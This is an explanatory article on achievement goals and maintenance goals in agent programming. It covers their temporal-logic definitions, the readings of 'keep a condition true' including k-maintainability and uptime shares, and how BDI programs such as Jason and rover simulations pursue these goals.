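# Achievement Goals and Maintenance Goals in Agent Task Specifications

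## What achievement goals and maintenance goals are

An achievement goal aims to bring about some state, and an agent drops it once it reaches that state. A maintenance goal aims to keep a condition true over time, and an agent does not drop it just because the condition holds. Booking a flight is an achievement goal, while keeping a website online and keeping intruders out of a network are maintenance goals. Both terms come from research on software agents, whose programmers have to specify goals precisely enough for a machine to act on them.

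A planetary rover is a common example in that research because it needs both kinds of goal at once. Harland, Thangarajah and Yorke-Smith (2022), in *Quantifying the Progress of Goals in Intelligent Agents*, describe a rover that leaves its base on Mars each day to explore a region. One of its goals is to measure a particular rock, which it can do by drilling out a small sample. It should also always keep enough battery charge to return to base. Once the rover has sampled the rock, that goal is complete and the rover can drop it. The charge goal still applies on the way to the next rock, and it constrains everything else the rover does, since driving and drilling both use power.

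### Agents, states and runs

Payne's (2013) course slides, *Intelligent Agents*, define an agent as a computer system that can act on its own in some environment to meet objectives delegated to it. The definition is broad enough to include a thermostat, which Payne considers an uninteresting agent because it only decides whether the heat should be on or off.

A state is one way the world could be at a given moment. For the rover, a state might record its location, its charge and whether it has a sample aboard. A run is the sequence of states that the agent and its environment pass through, with the agent's actions in between. One run of the rover might go: at base with 100% charge; drive; at the rock with 80%; drill; sample aboard with 70%; drive; back at base with 50%. The rover has many possible runs because the environment does not always respond to an action in the same way. For example,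 dust might settle on the solar panel, so that the rover returns to base with 20% charge instead of 50%.

Many of the agents in this literature have a belief-desire-intention (BDI) design. As Harland and colleagues describe it, a BDI program holds beliefs (its information about the world, which may be wrong), desires (goals it wishes to accomplish) and intentions (goals it has adopted together with plans for achieving them). Their rover can measure a rock with its spectroscope, which wears out drill bits, or with a thermal imaging device. Having the rock measured is a desire, which becomes an intention when the program adopts the thermal plan and starts to carry it out. For the charge goal, the rover can respond only to the charge it believes it has, so if its gauge is faulty, the program may believe the condition holds until the rover stops moving.

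Payne specifies an achievement task by a set of good states, and the agent succeeds if it can force the environment into at least one of them. He specifies a maintenance task by a set of bad states, and the agent succeeds if none of them ever occurs. In *The complexity of achievement and maintenance problems in agent-based systems*, Stewart turns each definition into a yes-or-no question about a given environment. For achievement, the question is whether some agent reaches a good state on every possible run. For maintenance, it is whether some agent avoids all bad states on every possible run. Within a run, one good state is enough for achievement, while maintenance depends on every state.

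### The goal taxonomy and the symbols ◇ and □

van Riemsdijk, Dastani and Winikoff (2008), in *Goals in Agent Systems*, reviewed the goal types that agent programmers were using and arranged them in a small tree. The top split is between goals about actions and goals about states. A perform goal, the goal to carry out some action, sits on the action side. The state side splits again, into goals that concern a single state and goals that concern multiple states. Achievement goals fall in the single-state branch, along with query goals, where the agent wants to find something out. Maintenance goals are the only type in the multiple-state branch.

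They also gave each type a formula in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of states. The formulas use the diamond, ◇, read as "eventually", and the box, □, read as "always". ◇f is true of a run if the condition f holds now or at some later moment, and □f is true of a run if f holds now and at every later moment.

| Goal | What it concerns | Formula | Read aloud |
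|---|---|---|---|
| Achievement | one state where f holds | ◇f | "eventually f" |
| Query | one state where the agent has an answer about f | ◇(Bf ∨ B¬f) | "eventually the agent believes f or believes not-f" |
| Maintenance | every state | □f | "always f" |
| Perform | an action a | ◇done(a) | "eventually the agent has done a" |

Each symbol can be defined in terms of the other. "Always f" means the same as "not eventually not-f", or □f = ¬◇¬f. So a maintenance goal for f fails at exactly the moment when an achievement goal for not-f would succeed. Stewart describes the agent and the environment as two players in a game. In that game, the rover's charge goal is defensive, because the environment wins if the battery goes flat even once.

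Van Riemsdijk and colleagues noted in 2008 that achievement goals had received the most attention of all these types. The diamond can still express many goals without the box. *General agents contain world models* (2025), a theoretical paper on agents that can pursue many different goals, uses only "eventually", "next" and "now" to express the goals in its results. One of its examples is a maintenance robot, but the robot's task is an achievement goal, which is to either fix a faulty machine or find an engineer and report that the machine is broken.

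For van Riemsdijk and colleagues, a goal requires both a set of preferred runs and an agent that has chosen to put effort into bringing one of them about. The formulas omit this choice, which separates a goal from a mere specification of behaviour. Suppose a rover never monitors its battery but, by luck, never runs low. Then □f is true of its run, but the rover was not pursuing f. Much of the difficulty with maintenance goals arises because the formula shows what happened to the condition but not whether anything was monitoring it.

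### Four differences

Achievement goals and maintenance goals differ most clearly in when they end. Harland and colleagues give an achievement goal a success condition and a failure condition, and the goal ends when the agent believes that either has come true. A maintenance goal, in their account, is never complete in that way. It persists until it stops being relevant or the agent gives up on it. An achievement goal can still take an unknown amount of time. In the tutoring program described in the textbook chapter *Agent Design Space*, some lessons have a fixed number of steps, others continue until the student has mastered a concept, and teaching as a whole can be an ongoing process that nobody expects the program to finish. Mastery of a concept is an achievement goal, however long it takes, because there is a state that would end it.

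Achievement and maintenance goals also differ in how they succeed. The rover's operators can identify the moment when the rock goal succeeded. The charge goal has no end point, so the most they can say is that it has not failed yet. (Some researchers use a weaker reading of "maintain" that allows a lapse if the agent repairs it.) Expectations about time differ too. Stewart's example of an achievement problem is an internet search, which should report quickly whether it has found the data. His example of a maintenance problem is a web crawler that should never get access to data it has no clearance for, a requirement that has no deadline.

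The two types of goal also differ in what the agent does once the condition holds. With an achievement goal, it stops and can spend its time and power on something else. With a maintenance goal, the condition normally holds, and the agent keeps monitoring it. Harland and colleagues draw the life of each type of goal as a diagram of stages, and only maintenance goals have the stage they call "monitoring". The agent leaves that stage when it believes the condition has failed or will fail, adopts an achievement goal to repair or prevent the failure, and then returns to monitoring.

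Whether an agent can satisfy a goal by doing nothing is the least clear-cut of the four. An idle agent can satisfy an achievement goal if the state already holds or someone else brings it about, but an agent usually has such a goal because neither is the case. Idleness is often a good strategy for maintenance goals. A rover that never leaves its charging station keeps its battery full for as long as the station works. *Intention Progression with Maintenance Goals* (Wu, Yao and colleagues, 2023) describes a scheduler for agents with both kinds of goal, which makes the agent wait when it has nothing left to achieve and no condition has failed. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (Sifakis, 2026) makes the general point under other names. An autonomous car needs both "invariant" goals, such as never colliding with anything, and "transient" goals, such as reaching a destination, because the first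 kind prevents bad outcomes without ensuring progress and the second ensures progress without preventing bad outcomes.

How well an agent can keep a condition true by doing nothing depends on the environment. In a house that loses heat, a thermostat that does nothing fails within hours on a cold night. Van Riemsdijk and colleagues observe that keeping a condition true can also require an agent to refrain from an action it would otherwise take. This can be so even when the agent does not need to act. An agent that stays still because it has checked and found nothing wrong differs from one that has switched off, although the two would look the same to an observer until something went wrong.

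### Three hard cases

A maintenance goal can have an end point, as in "keep the door shut until noon". Temporal logic writes "until" as U. The formula f U g is true of a run if g holds at some moment and f holds at every moment before that. Here f is "the door is shut" and g is "it is noon". The symbol is stricter than ordinary English. If the order is "keep the door shut until the relief guard arrives" and the relief never comes, the formula is false even if the door stays shut for ever. Programmers routinely give maintenance goals end points. Wu and colleagues attach to every maintenance goal a time after which the agent should drop it. Harland and colleagues give their rover a goal to keep its charge above 30% while it is away from base. This goal lapses when no priority science targets remain, because it no longer serves a purpose. They note that the rover is not trying to use up the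 targets.

An end point gives the door goal a definite moment of success, but the test for success has to cover the whole morning. Finding the door shut at noon doesn't show whether it was open at ten.

"Back up the files every night" sounds like upkeep, but on its face it is a repeated achievement goal. Each night the program makes a copy, succeeds and stops. Van Riemsdijk and colleagues list achieving something every day as a variant of the achievement goal that they left for future work. Rewriting the instruction as the maintenance goal "there is always a backup less than 24 hours old" would change its meaning slightly. If "night" runs from ten in the evening to six in the morning, a program can make Monday's copy at the start of the night and Tuesday's at the end, which backs up the files every night but leaves 32 hours between copies.

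"Patrol the building" names an activity with no end state. The closest type in the taxonomy is the perform goal, since the order is about what the guard does. But a perform goal is over when the agent has carried out its plan once, and one round does not fulfill an order to patrol. Presumably whoever gave the order wants a condition to hold, such as no intruder staying in the building unnoticed. Patrolling serves that maintenance goal but does not guarantee it, since a guard can walk every corridor without paying attention.

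### Can bounded tasks replace a maintenance goal?

In two of these cases, the backups and the patrol, people want a lasting condition but ask for a series of separate jobs. This is common and understandable, because a bounded task, one with a stated end, a success test and limited time and resources, is easy to check and delegate, unlike an open-ended goal. So it matters whether a designer can replace a maintenance goal with a series of bounded tasks, and what the designer gives up by doing so.

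In the simulation by Wu and colleagues, the rover has a battery of 40 units and moves around a grid with a charging depot in the middle. Each move uses one unit. Call the rover's margin the charge it has left minus the number of moves it needs to get back to the depot. Every move away from the depot lowers the margin by two, because the battery loses a unit and the depot is one move further away. Suppose that instead of tracking its margin all the time, the rover gets a bounded task every five moves, which is to check the margin and go back to recharge if it is ten or less. Five moves can lower the margin by at most ten, so the rover always makes it back. In this simulation, the series of checks works as well as the maintenance goal.

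That works because only movement drains the battery, and the designer knows exactly how fast. But if a cell fails and the battery loses fifteen units between two checks, a rover that passed the first check with a margin of twelve will be stranded by the second.

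## What it means to keep a condition true

An agent with the goal □f fails if f is ever false, even briefly. That suits a rover that cannot recharge after it has stopped, but it suits a cleaner less well, since everyone expects a room to get dirty between visits. Baral and Eiter's *A Polynomial-time Algorithm for Constructing k-Maintainable Policies* uses the order "keep the room clean" to show that a maintenance goal can have several meanings. A cleaner can do well under one meaning and fail badly under another.

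### Never dirty, or always cleaned again

On the strictest reading, □f, the condition f never fails. Payne's and Stewart's definitions take this reading, requiring the agent to avoid every bad state. If f is "the room is clean", a spilled cup of coffee violates □f even if the cleaner wipes it up a minute later. In *Maintenance Goals of Agents in a Dynamic Environment*, Baral, Eiter and colleagues consider this too strong as a general account because, in their view, maintaining something implies that it deteriorates and someone restores it.

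A looser reading permits a lapse as long as f comes back:

□(¬f → ◇f)

In words, whenever f is false, f is true at some later moment. Baral and colleagues use the shorter, equivalent formula □◇f, "always eventually f". The longer formula implies □◇f because it guarantees ◇f at every moment when f is false, and ◇f is already true when f is true, since "eventually" includes the present. Conversely, if ◇f is true at every moment, it is true at the moments when f is false.

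The short form shows how little this reading demands. Suppose the cleaner comes on days 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, and the room stays clean only on the day of a visit. There is always another visit to come, so □◇f is true. Yet the room is clean on just 11 of the first 1,024 days and 21 of the first 1,048,576, and the proportion of clean days falls towards zero. Baral and Eiter object to □◇f partly because it sets no limit on how soon the room must be clean again.

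### Deadlines and shares of time

A deadline rules out the doubling schedule. Temporal logic has a symbol for "at the next moment", ○, so that ○○f means that f holds two steps from now. The requirement that f be true again within k steps is then

□(f ∨ ○f ∨ ○○f ∨ …), with k circles in the last term.

At every moment, f holds at that moment or at one of the next k moments. If k is zero, this is the same as □f. If each step is a day and k is 2, the doubling cleaner fails on day 5, because the room is dirty on days 5, 6 and 7.

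The deadline limits how long each lapse lasts but not how many there are. A cleaner who comes every third day always meets a two-day deadline, though the room is dirty two days out of three. Anyone who cares about the total has to count:

(moments in the period when f holds) ÷ (all moments in the period) ≥ p

A maintenance goal can require a condition f to hold for at least a fraction p of the time. Linear temporal logic has no operator for counting, so this reading needs arithmetic as well as logic. It is familiar from online services, where f is "the service is up" and p is an availability target such as 99.9%. A service with that target can be down for 43.2 of the 43,200 minutes in a 30-day month and still meet it.

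| Target | Downtime allowed per day | Per 30-day month | Per 365-day year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 14.4 minutes | 7.2 hours | 87.6 hours |
| 99.9% | 86.4 seconds | 43.2 minutes | 8.76 hours |
| 99.99% | 8.64 seconds | 4.32 minutes | 52.6 minutes |
| 99.999% | 0.86 seconds | 25.9 seconds | 5.26 minutes |

The period matters as much as the percentage. At 99.9%, an eight-hour outage is about eleven times the downtime allowed in a month, but it fits within the downtime allowed in a year. If the target sets no period, no single outage can violate it, because even a ten-year outage doesn't change the long-run average over an endless run.

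An operator who cares about how much of the time a condition holds and how quickly it is restored has to specify both, because meeting one requirement doesn't guarantee meeting the other. A service that goes down once a month for 40 minutes meets a 99.9% uptime target but misses a five-minute recovery deadline. A service that drops out for one second in every ten always meets that deadline but is up only 90% of the time.

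### When the environment interferes

All of these readings judge an agent by what happens to f, whoever caused it. Baral and colleagues argue that this is unfair to some agents. In their example, a customer service agent has to keep an inbox empty by processing and removing the messages that customers add. If the messages come fast enough, the inbox is never empty again, so even □◇f is false, however diligent the agent is. They would still say that this agent maintains the inbox, just as nobody would blame a cleaner for a dirty room if its occupants keep sending the cleaner away.

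A sequence of states does not record who did what, so it may not distinguish an overwhelmed agent from one that ignores its messages. Both can have an inbox that is never empty. Baral and colleagues therefore separate the agent's actions from the environment's. In their terms, a control is the agent's rule for choosing actions. It assigns an action to each state in which the agent has something to do. They then collect every state reachable from the starting states through any mixture of the control's actions and the environment's. A control *k-maintains* a condition f if, from each of these states, the agent gets to a state where f holds within k steps, provided that the environment does not act during those steps. The condition is k-maintainable if some control does this.

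The guarantee still holds if an outside action interrupts a repair. The action moves the system to another reachable state, and from there the agent again needs at most k undisturbed steps to restore the condition.

Baral and colleagues also express the idea in temporal logic. They use the label "interfered" for a state that an outside action has just produced. Then they take the deadline formula and replace f with "interfered or f":

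□(g ∨ ○g ∨ ○○g ∨ …), where g is "interfered ∨ f" and the last term has k circles.

The formula sets a deadline that allows for interruptions. It is slightly more lenient than the definition because it gives the agent one extra step after each outside action. The difference is clearest when k is zero, since the definition then requires f to hold in every reachable state, while the formula allows f to be false in any state that an outside action has just produced.

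Nakamura, Baral and Bjäreland introduced the idea to research on agents in *Maintainability* (2000). Baral and Eiter credit the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra with discovering it in 1974, under the name self-stabilization, for networks of computers that have to recover from faults.

### The two buffers

Baral and colleagues work through an example with two buffers, storage areas that hold up to three objects each. Outside actions insert objects into an intake buffer, one at a time, whenever it has room. The agent can move an object from the intake buffer to a processing buffer, move one back, or process an object in the processing buffer, which removes it. Its goal is to keep the intake buffer empty. The notation ⟨2,1⟩ means two objects in the intake buffer and one in the processing buffer. A sensible control moves an object out of the intake buffer whenever that buffer has an object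 and the processing buffer has room, and otherwise processes one.

Starting from empty buffers, a few insertions and moves can lead to ⟨1,2⟩. One more move would empty the intake buffer, but suppose an insertion comes first:

- The insertion leads to ⟨2,2⟩.
- The agent moves an object, which leads to ⟨1,3⟩.
- The processing buffer is now full, so the agent processes an object, which leads back to ⟨1,2⟩.

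This can repeat for ever. The agent processes one object for every object that arrives, but the intake buffer is never empty again. Baral and colleagues point out that similar runs exist for every control. So no agent can guarantee □◇f here, and they say that the system is not *stabilizable* for this goal.

It is, however, 6-maintainable. The worst state is ⟨3,3⟩, where both buffers are full. Three processing steps lead to ⟨3,0⟩, and then three moves lead to ⟨0,3⟩. Every other state needs fewer than six steps, so the agent can always empty the intake buffer if it gets six steps without an insertion. Emptying both buffers from ⟨3,3⟩ would take nine steps.

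Another option is to lower the standard, for example to at most two objects in the intake buffer. The agent can then guarantee that it will always get back to this condition, whatever the environment does. The buffer is full at three objects, so nothing more can go in, and the agent needs at most two steps to get it down to two.

Nakamura and colleagues also define a middle ground, (k,l)-supportability, in which the agent has to reach f within k actions in total, of which up to l may be outside actions. In the buffer example, each insertion adds at most two steps for the agent. The agent empties the intake buffer within nine actions if no more than one of them is an insertion, and within twelve if no more than two are. Continuing the pattern, the agent can cope with any rate of insertion below the loop's rate of one action in three.

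### What k-maintenance leaves out

Under this definition, an agent that never restores f still counts as maintaining it if outside actions keep interrupting. Whether that is reasonable depends on whether anyone can stop the interruptions. Nakamura and colleagues suggest using k to limit them. If the agent needs k steps and each step takes at most t seconds, a system can admit one outside action every k × t seconds. With one-second steps, the buffers would accept an insertion every six seconds, and the agent would always have time to empty the intake buffer between insertions. They note that database systems similarly block outside updates until automatic repairs finish.

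The definition also permits an agent to undo its own work. It requires a path back to f from every reachable state, but a state where f already holds meets that requirement whatever the agent does next. So an agent could empty the intake buffer, then keep moving an object back in and out again forever. Even with no interference, the buffer would be empty only half the time, but the agent would still be 6-maintaining its emptiness. A designer can rule this out by also requiring that the agent never make f false itself.

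Nakamura and colleagues presented k-maintainability as a weaker version of stabilizability and offered a proof that every stabilizable condition is maintainable. Baral and colleagues later described an exception, a condition that only an outside action can bring about. For example, a shop assistant may have to keep a shelf stocked but depend on a supplier for deliveries. If deliveries always come eventually, the shelf is full again and again, so □◇f is true. But the assistant cannot fill it alone in any number of steps, so the condition is not k-maintainable for any k. Whether a condition is k-maintainable therefore depends on what the agent can restore by itself, not on how often the condition holds.

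This definition is practical in one respect, because a computer can often find a suitable control. Baral and colleagues give an algorithm that either finds a k-maintaining control or shows that none exists. If the input lists every state, the algorithm runs in time polynomial in the size of the list, and linear when k is small. They also prove that the problem is P-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems solvable in polynomial time and probably can't be sped up much by using many processors at once. The problem remains P-complete even if k is 1, every action has a single predictable result, and there is only one kind of outside action.

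The problem takes much more computation if the input describes states by variables, such as a rover's location and charge, instead of listing them. Twenty yes-or-no variables can describe 1,048,576 states. In this form the problem is EXP-complete, so any algorithm needs exponential time in the worst case. Much of the difficulty comes from interference by outside actions. Without them, and with k fixed, this version is co-NP-complete, which researchers generally believe is easier.

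Baral and colleagues also ran their programs on larger buffers, starting with a few objects and aiming to empty both buffers. The smallest k that worked was one more than twice the capacity of each buffer, so two 30-object buffers need 61 undisturbed steps. A bigger buffer can absorb more insertions, but the guarantee depends on a longer undisturbed period.

### Promises to maintain something

People often have others maintain things for them, and what they take "maintain" to mean then becomes part of a contract. *Maintenance commitments* (Telang, Singh and Yorke-Smith, 2023) studies promises of this kind between agents. Earlier researchers had treated them as promises that a condition p would always be true. Telang and colleagues object that a gardener who promises to keep a lawn green would then break the promise at the first brown patch, even if the gardener treated it at once. Similarly,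 an engine manufacturer that promises to keep an aircraft's engine running would break its promise as soon as the engine needed a repair.

Their alternative has six parts. The debtor makes the promise and the creditor receives it. The other four parts are the conditions that bring the promise into force, that the debtor must maintain, that end the promise, and that count as failure. In the lawn example, the gardener promises the owner that once they have agreed a contract, the lawn will be green until the contract expires, and the promise fails if the lawn dies. If the lawn turns brown, the promise enters a stage called "sustain", in which the gardener should be restoring the lawn. The promise leaves that stage when the lawn is green again, or is violated if the lawn dies first.

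This matches ordinary expectations better than "always green", but it sets no deadline for repairs, although Telang and colleagues assume that an agent's own maintenance goals do not stay in need of repair for ever. Under their rules, the promise also counts as satisfied if the contract expires during the "sustain" stage. So a gardener could let the lawn turn brown in the first week of a one-year contract, leave it brown for the rest of the year, and still keep the promise, as long as the grass did not die.

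An earlier version, *Maintenance Commitments and Goals* (Telang, Singh and Yorke-Smith, 2014), moves a promise to the repair stage only when the debtor believes that the condition has failed or is about to fail. If the owner sees brown grass and the gardener doesn't, the promise doesn't enter that stage until the owner tells the gardener. The 2023 version sets this problem aside by assuming that both sides agree about the state of the promise. Without that assumption, a gardener who never checked the lawn would have an excuse for not repairing it.

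### Conditions that nobody can restore

The dead lawn differs from the brown one because no amount of work will make the same grass green again. A condition f is irrecoverable if, once it fails, it stays false:

□(¬f → □¬f)

A leaked secret is the clearest case of a violation that can't be fully undone. Let f be "no outsider has learned the password". Changing the password after a leak makes the stolen one useless, but the outsider still knows what they read while it worked. If the secret is a list of patients' diagnoses, there is no equivalent change that would make the leaked list useless.

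Most of the differences between the readings disappear when a condition is irrecoverable. If f fails at some moment, it stays false from then on, so ◇f is false at that moment and □◇f is false of the run. A requirement to restore f within k steps also fails, for any k. So a run satisfies "always restored" or "restored within k steps" only if it satisfies □f.

The allowance for interference disappears too. If an outside action could make f false, the agent could not make it true again, so f would not be k-maintainable for any k. Baral and colleagues give a small example in which an outside action can push the system into a dead end. Adding an action that leads out of the dead end makes the system 3-maintainable. To k-maintain a secret, an agent must therefore make every leak impossible, not just try to prevent leaks.

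Counting the days on which a condition held gives misleading results. A company that keeps its customer records secret for 29 days and leaks them at the start of the 30th scores 96.7% for the month. The score is correct, but no customer would say the company mostly kept the records secret.

Some repairs restore the condition without restoring what people cared about. Nakamura and colleagues describe a database with a table of employees and a table of departments and their managers. The condition to maintain is that the tables agree. If someone deletes an employee who manages a department, the department's entry refers to a manager who is no longer in the employee table. The automatic repair in their example deletes the department and everyone in it. The tables agree again, so the database has recovered with respect to f, but the other employees' records are gone. Whether a failure is recoverable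 depends on how the designer describes the condition.

### Uptime and security

Uptime is recoverable, since a service can come back after an outage, so a share of time fits it well. An operator can also check the share for a finished month against the logs, which isn't possible for a promise about an endless run. But the share doesn't show how the downtime is distributed. At 99.9%, a service could use its monthly allowance of 43.2 minutes by going down for one second in every 1,000, which most customers of an online shop would hardly notice, or in a single outage on the busiest evening of the month. An uptime goal therefore needs a deadline for each repair as well as a share.

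The allowance for interference in k-maintainability fits uptime less well, at least from the customers' point of view. Baral and colleagues compare a constant stream of updates to a denial-of-service attack, and argue that we can't fault a database's repair rules for failing to keep up with one. That is a fair way to judge the repair rules, but it doesn't help customers who can't reach a shop during an attack that its software would have recovered if the attacker had stopped.

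The allowance fits security even worse, because there the interference is the threat. Suppose a security team has a procedure that removes any intruder from a network within k steps if nobody interferes. An intruder who undoes one of the team's steps before each repair is finished could stay forever, and the team would still be k-maintaining an intruder-free network.

Security includes both recoverable and irrecoverable conditions, so no single reading fits all of it. Keeping a system available is an uptime goal. Files that an attacker has altered can be restored from a good backup, so a deadline for restoring them makes sense. Secrecy cannot be restored once lost, so it requires □f.

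A recoverable condition can help protect an irrecoverable one. Suppose that an intruder needs at least an hour inside a network to find and copy the customer records, and that the security team always removes intruders within 30 minutes, whatever they do to resist. Then "no intruder is in the network" sometimes fails, but "no intruder has the records" never does. The team has to know how long it takes to do permanent damage and set a shorter deadline for removal. The same applies to the rover, which can recover from a small margin but not from a flat battery far from the depot.

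## How agent programs pursue maintenance goals

The formula □f defines which runs satisfy the goal, but an agent needs further rules to act on it. In a BDI program, these rules determine when the agent starts, pauses and stops working on a goal as its beliefs change.

### The life of a goal

Van Riemsdijk and colleagues describe most goals as going through the same stages. A newly adopted goal starts out suspended, which means the agent has it but is not working on it. Once the agent activates the goal, it makes a plan and carries it out step by step. If something more urgent comes up, the agent may suspend the goal again, and the unfinished plan waits until the agent returns to it. When the agent drops the goal, it also discards the plan.

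Each goal has rules, and each rule activates, suspends or drops the goal when the agent believes the rule's condition holds. An achievement goal has one rule that activates it immediately after adoption and another that drops it when it succeeds or fails. If a plan ends before the goal has succeeded or failed, the agent makes another plan.

A maintenance goal for f has two different rules:

- If the agent believes that f is false, it activates the goal.
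- If the agent believes that f is true, it suspends the goal.

Neither rule drops the goal, so it lasts as long as the program runs. This is reactive maintenance, in which the agent acts only after f has failed. Van Riemsdijk and colleagues settled for this approach because preventing failures takes more advanced reasoning, which is hard to express as tests on what the agent currently believes.

The agent applies these two rules only when it has no plan under way. Suppose a robot has to keep a room free of litter, and its plan is to sweep the whole floor. If a visitor picks up the only piece of litter while the robot is sweeping, the robot sweeps the rest of the floor anyway.

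The word "suspended" has different meanings in these systems. For van Riemsdijk and colleagues, a suspended maintenance goal is in its normal state, and the agent still tests whether f has failed. Harland and colleagues call that state "monitoring". In their scheme, an agent that suspends a maintenance goal stops checking the condition and abandons any repair in progress. If the goal "no intruder is in the network" is suspended, the agent therefore keeps checking for intruders under the first scheme but not under the second.

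### A maintenance goal in Jason

Jason is an interpreter for the agent programming language AgentSpeak, which has no special construct for maintenance goals. Hübner, Bordini and Wooldridge, in *Programming Declarative Goals Using Plan Patterns*, show that a programmer can build one from ordinary plans. An AgentSpeak plan consists of a triggering event, a context that has to hold, and a list of steps. A minus sign in front of a belief stands for the event of losing it, and an exclamation mark sets an achievement goal. If g is the condition to maintain, the pattern is:

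```
g.
-g : true <- !g.
F(P)
```

The first line gives the agent the belief g when it starts up, whether or not g is true. The agent needs this belief because the second line responds to its loss. If g is false, the agent may drop the belief when it first perceives its surroundings, which triggers the second line.

The second line makes the agent adopt an achievement goal to bring g about whenever it loses the belief g. The line's context is "true", so it applies in all circumstances.

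In the third line, P stands for the programmer's plans for achieving g, and F stands for a further pattern that determines how persistently the agent tries. Hübner and colleagues recommend "blind commitment", under which the agent stops trying only when it believes g. This pattern adds a test for g to the end of every plan, so a plan that finishes without achieving g counts as a failure. It also makes the agent try again after a failure or when none of its plans currently applies.

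Once the agent believes g again, it drops the achievement goal. Only the second line remains, and it triggers when the agent next stops believing g. Until then, none of the agent's current goals represents the maintenance goal, so the agent can't take it into account when choosing what to do.

### The museum robot

Hübner and colleagues demonstrate their patterns with a robot that cleans a museum by day and patrols it at night. It also has a maintenance goal of keeping its battery charged, represented by the belief "battery charged". A reading below 20% removes this belief, and a reading of 100% restores it. Between those levels the belief doesn't change, so at 60% the robot believes its battery is charged if it is working, but not if it is recharging. Without the gap between the two thresholds, the robot might leave the power supply at 21% and have to return within minutes.

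A typical recharge goes as follows:

- A reading of 19% removes the belief, and the robot adopts an achievement goal to restore it.
- The robot is not at the power supply, so it goes there. The test at the end of the plan fails, because the battery isn't full.
- The robot tries again. It is now at the power supply, so a different plan applies, and it plugs itself in.
- A reading of 100% restores the belief, and the robot drops the achievement goal.

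At sunset, the robot adopts an achievement goal called "patrol", and its only plan is to wander while its battery is charged. The goal is deliberately unachievable, because nothing in the program can give the robot the belief "patrol". Each time the robot finishes wandering, the program checks for that belief, doesn't find it, and the robot starts again. At dawn the robot loses the belief "night", and a rule then ends the goal and records it as a success.

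This is a neat way to express an open-ended activity in a language designed for goals that end. But the patrol counts as successful once the night is over, even if the robot spent all of it at the power supply.

### Acting before the condition fails

Reactive maintenance can work well if the condition leaves a reserve. The museum robot responds at 20%, when it can still reach the power supply. If its condition were "the battery is not empty", it would respond only when it could no longer move. Wu and colleagues recommend such a reserve when an agent can't predict how fast its battery will drain.

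Hübner and colleagues acknowledge that a realistic agent also needs plans to prevent failures. A proactive agent looks ahead and acts when it predicts that the condition will fail. In *On the Life-Cycle of BDI Agent Goals*, Thangarajah, Harland and colleagues describe a robot called Alpha that searches for survivors of an air crash. At one point, Alpha has 30 minutes of battery life left and expects to need at least 15 minutes to return to its search area. If the trip back to base takes as long, it would have no time left to search, so it recharges first.

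Thangarajah and colleagues separate the goal of repairing a failure from the goal of preventing one, because the two can require quite different behaviour. In Harland and colleagues' example, a rover recovers from a failure by stopping to recharge in the sun, and prevents one by driving more slowly or leaving less important rocks for later.

An agent program can predict a failure by adding up the designer's estimates of the resources each plan needs. The rover's trip to a rock and a canyon takes between 560 and 1,120 seconds, depending on which plans the rover chooses along the way. If energy estimates have a similar range, a rover that relies on the highest estimate will recharge more often than it needs to, while one that relies on the lowest may run short.

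Harland and colleagues note that lookahead is not fully reliable and covers only a limited period. If the program checks only the agent's own plans, it also misses failures with other causes. For example, it can predict that driving to the canyon will drain the battery, but not that dust will cover the solar panel.

Lookahead also helps when maintenance means refraining from an action. In *Rich Goal Types in Agent Programming*, Dastani, van Riemsdijk and Winikoff (2011) give the example of a personal assistant program that must not book travel until someone has approved the budget, which they write as (¬bookTravel) U budgetApproved. A reactive rule would respond only after the program had booked the trip, so the program has to check each action before taking it and reject any that would break the condition.

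### What proactivity saves

Wu and colleagues compared reactive and proactive agents in their simulated rover world, using methods that Duff, Harland and Thangarajah published in 2006. The reactive rover had to head for the depot when its charge fell to 20 of its 40 units. The proactive rover had to keep more charge than it needed to return to the depot from wherever it was, and it recharged before setting out if it predicted that the next trip would break this condition.

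The rovers had between 1 and 15 places to visit. They all visited every place, but the reactive rover used the most battery on average over 100 runs. Much of this is due to the fixed limit of 20 units, which has to be that high to be safe everywhere because the far corner of the grid is about 20 moves from the depot. The reactive rover therefore turns back with half its charge left even when it is right next to the depot.

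Wu and colleagues also tested their own scheduler, which simulates many possible orders of steps before choosing the next one. It used less battery than either of the 2006 methods, and its advantage grew with the number of places. This was partly because it could combine trips. Its proactive version did better than its reactive one.

The experiment measured how efficiently the rovers kept going, not how reliably they kept the condition true. Prediction was also easy, because each move used exactly one unit. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about goals such as network security, where the main difficulty is predicting failures.

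### Conditions on every step of a plan

A planner is a program that works out a sequence of actions before the agent starts. It can reject any sequence that would break a maintenance condition at any point.

Suppose a rover with 40 units of charge uses one unit per move and has to visit two rocks. Rock A is 12 moves from the depot, rock B is 18 moves from the depot, and the rocks are 15 moves apart. If visiting both rocks is the only goal, the planner can send the rover to A and then straight to B, which takes 27 moves. If the rover must also always have enough charge to return to the depot, the planner has to reject this route, because the rover would reach B with 13 units left and need 18 to return. The planner can instead send the rover back to the depot to recharge after A.

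In *Intention Progression with Temporally Extended Goals*, Yao, Alechina and Logan apply this treatment to BDI programs. In their system, an "always" goal has no plans of its own and only restricts how the agent pursues its other goals. They tested it with a rover that had a 50-unit battery and 8 to 15 soil experiments to do on a grid with ten holes. The rover's movement plans ignored the holes, but a scheduler simulated different combinations of plans and gave an infinite penalty to any that led into a hole or emptied the battery.

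Given up to 11 experiments, the rover completed all of them without breaking either condition. Given 15, it completed 14.5 on average. Yao and colleagues point out that some of the larger sets may have been impossible, since the rover could recharge only once. Choosing the next plan took about 50 milliseconds, even with 15 experiments.

An achievement goal, "the battery is full at some point", sent the rover to recharge. The maintenance goal, "the battery is never empty", only ruled out plans that put off the recharge for too long.

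In this system, the agent drops an "always" goal after the first violation. That makes sense for a rover stuck in a hole, but not for a condition the agent could restore. An older system, the Procedural Reasoning System (PRS), let programmers choose between "passive preserve" and "active preserve" goals. As Yao and colleagues describe it, an agent with a passive preserve goal abandons its current task if the condition fails. With an active preserve goal, the agent pauses the task and tries to restore the condition, abandoning the task only if it can't.

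In a finite plan, "always" means "until the plan ends". A plan that leaves the rover at a distant rock with one unit of charge therefore still satisfies the goal "the battery is never empty". Yao and colleagues avoid this by including a later return to base in every experiment goal.

### When goals conflict

A recharging robot can't patrol or clean, so the programmer has to decide which goal takes priority. The museum robot's wandering plan applies only when the battery is charged. Hübner and colleagues prefer to suspend the cleaning goal explicitly during a recharge, because otherwise the program keeps attempting it without a usable plan. The two lines that do this appear to be swapped in their printed program, which suspends cleaning when the battery becomes charged and resumes it when the charge runs low.

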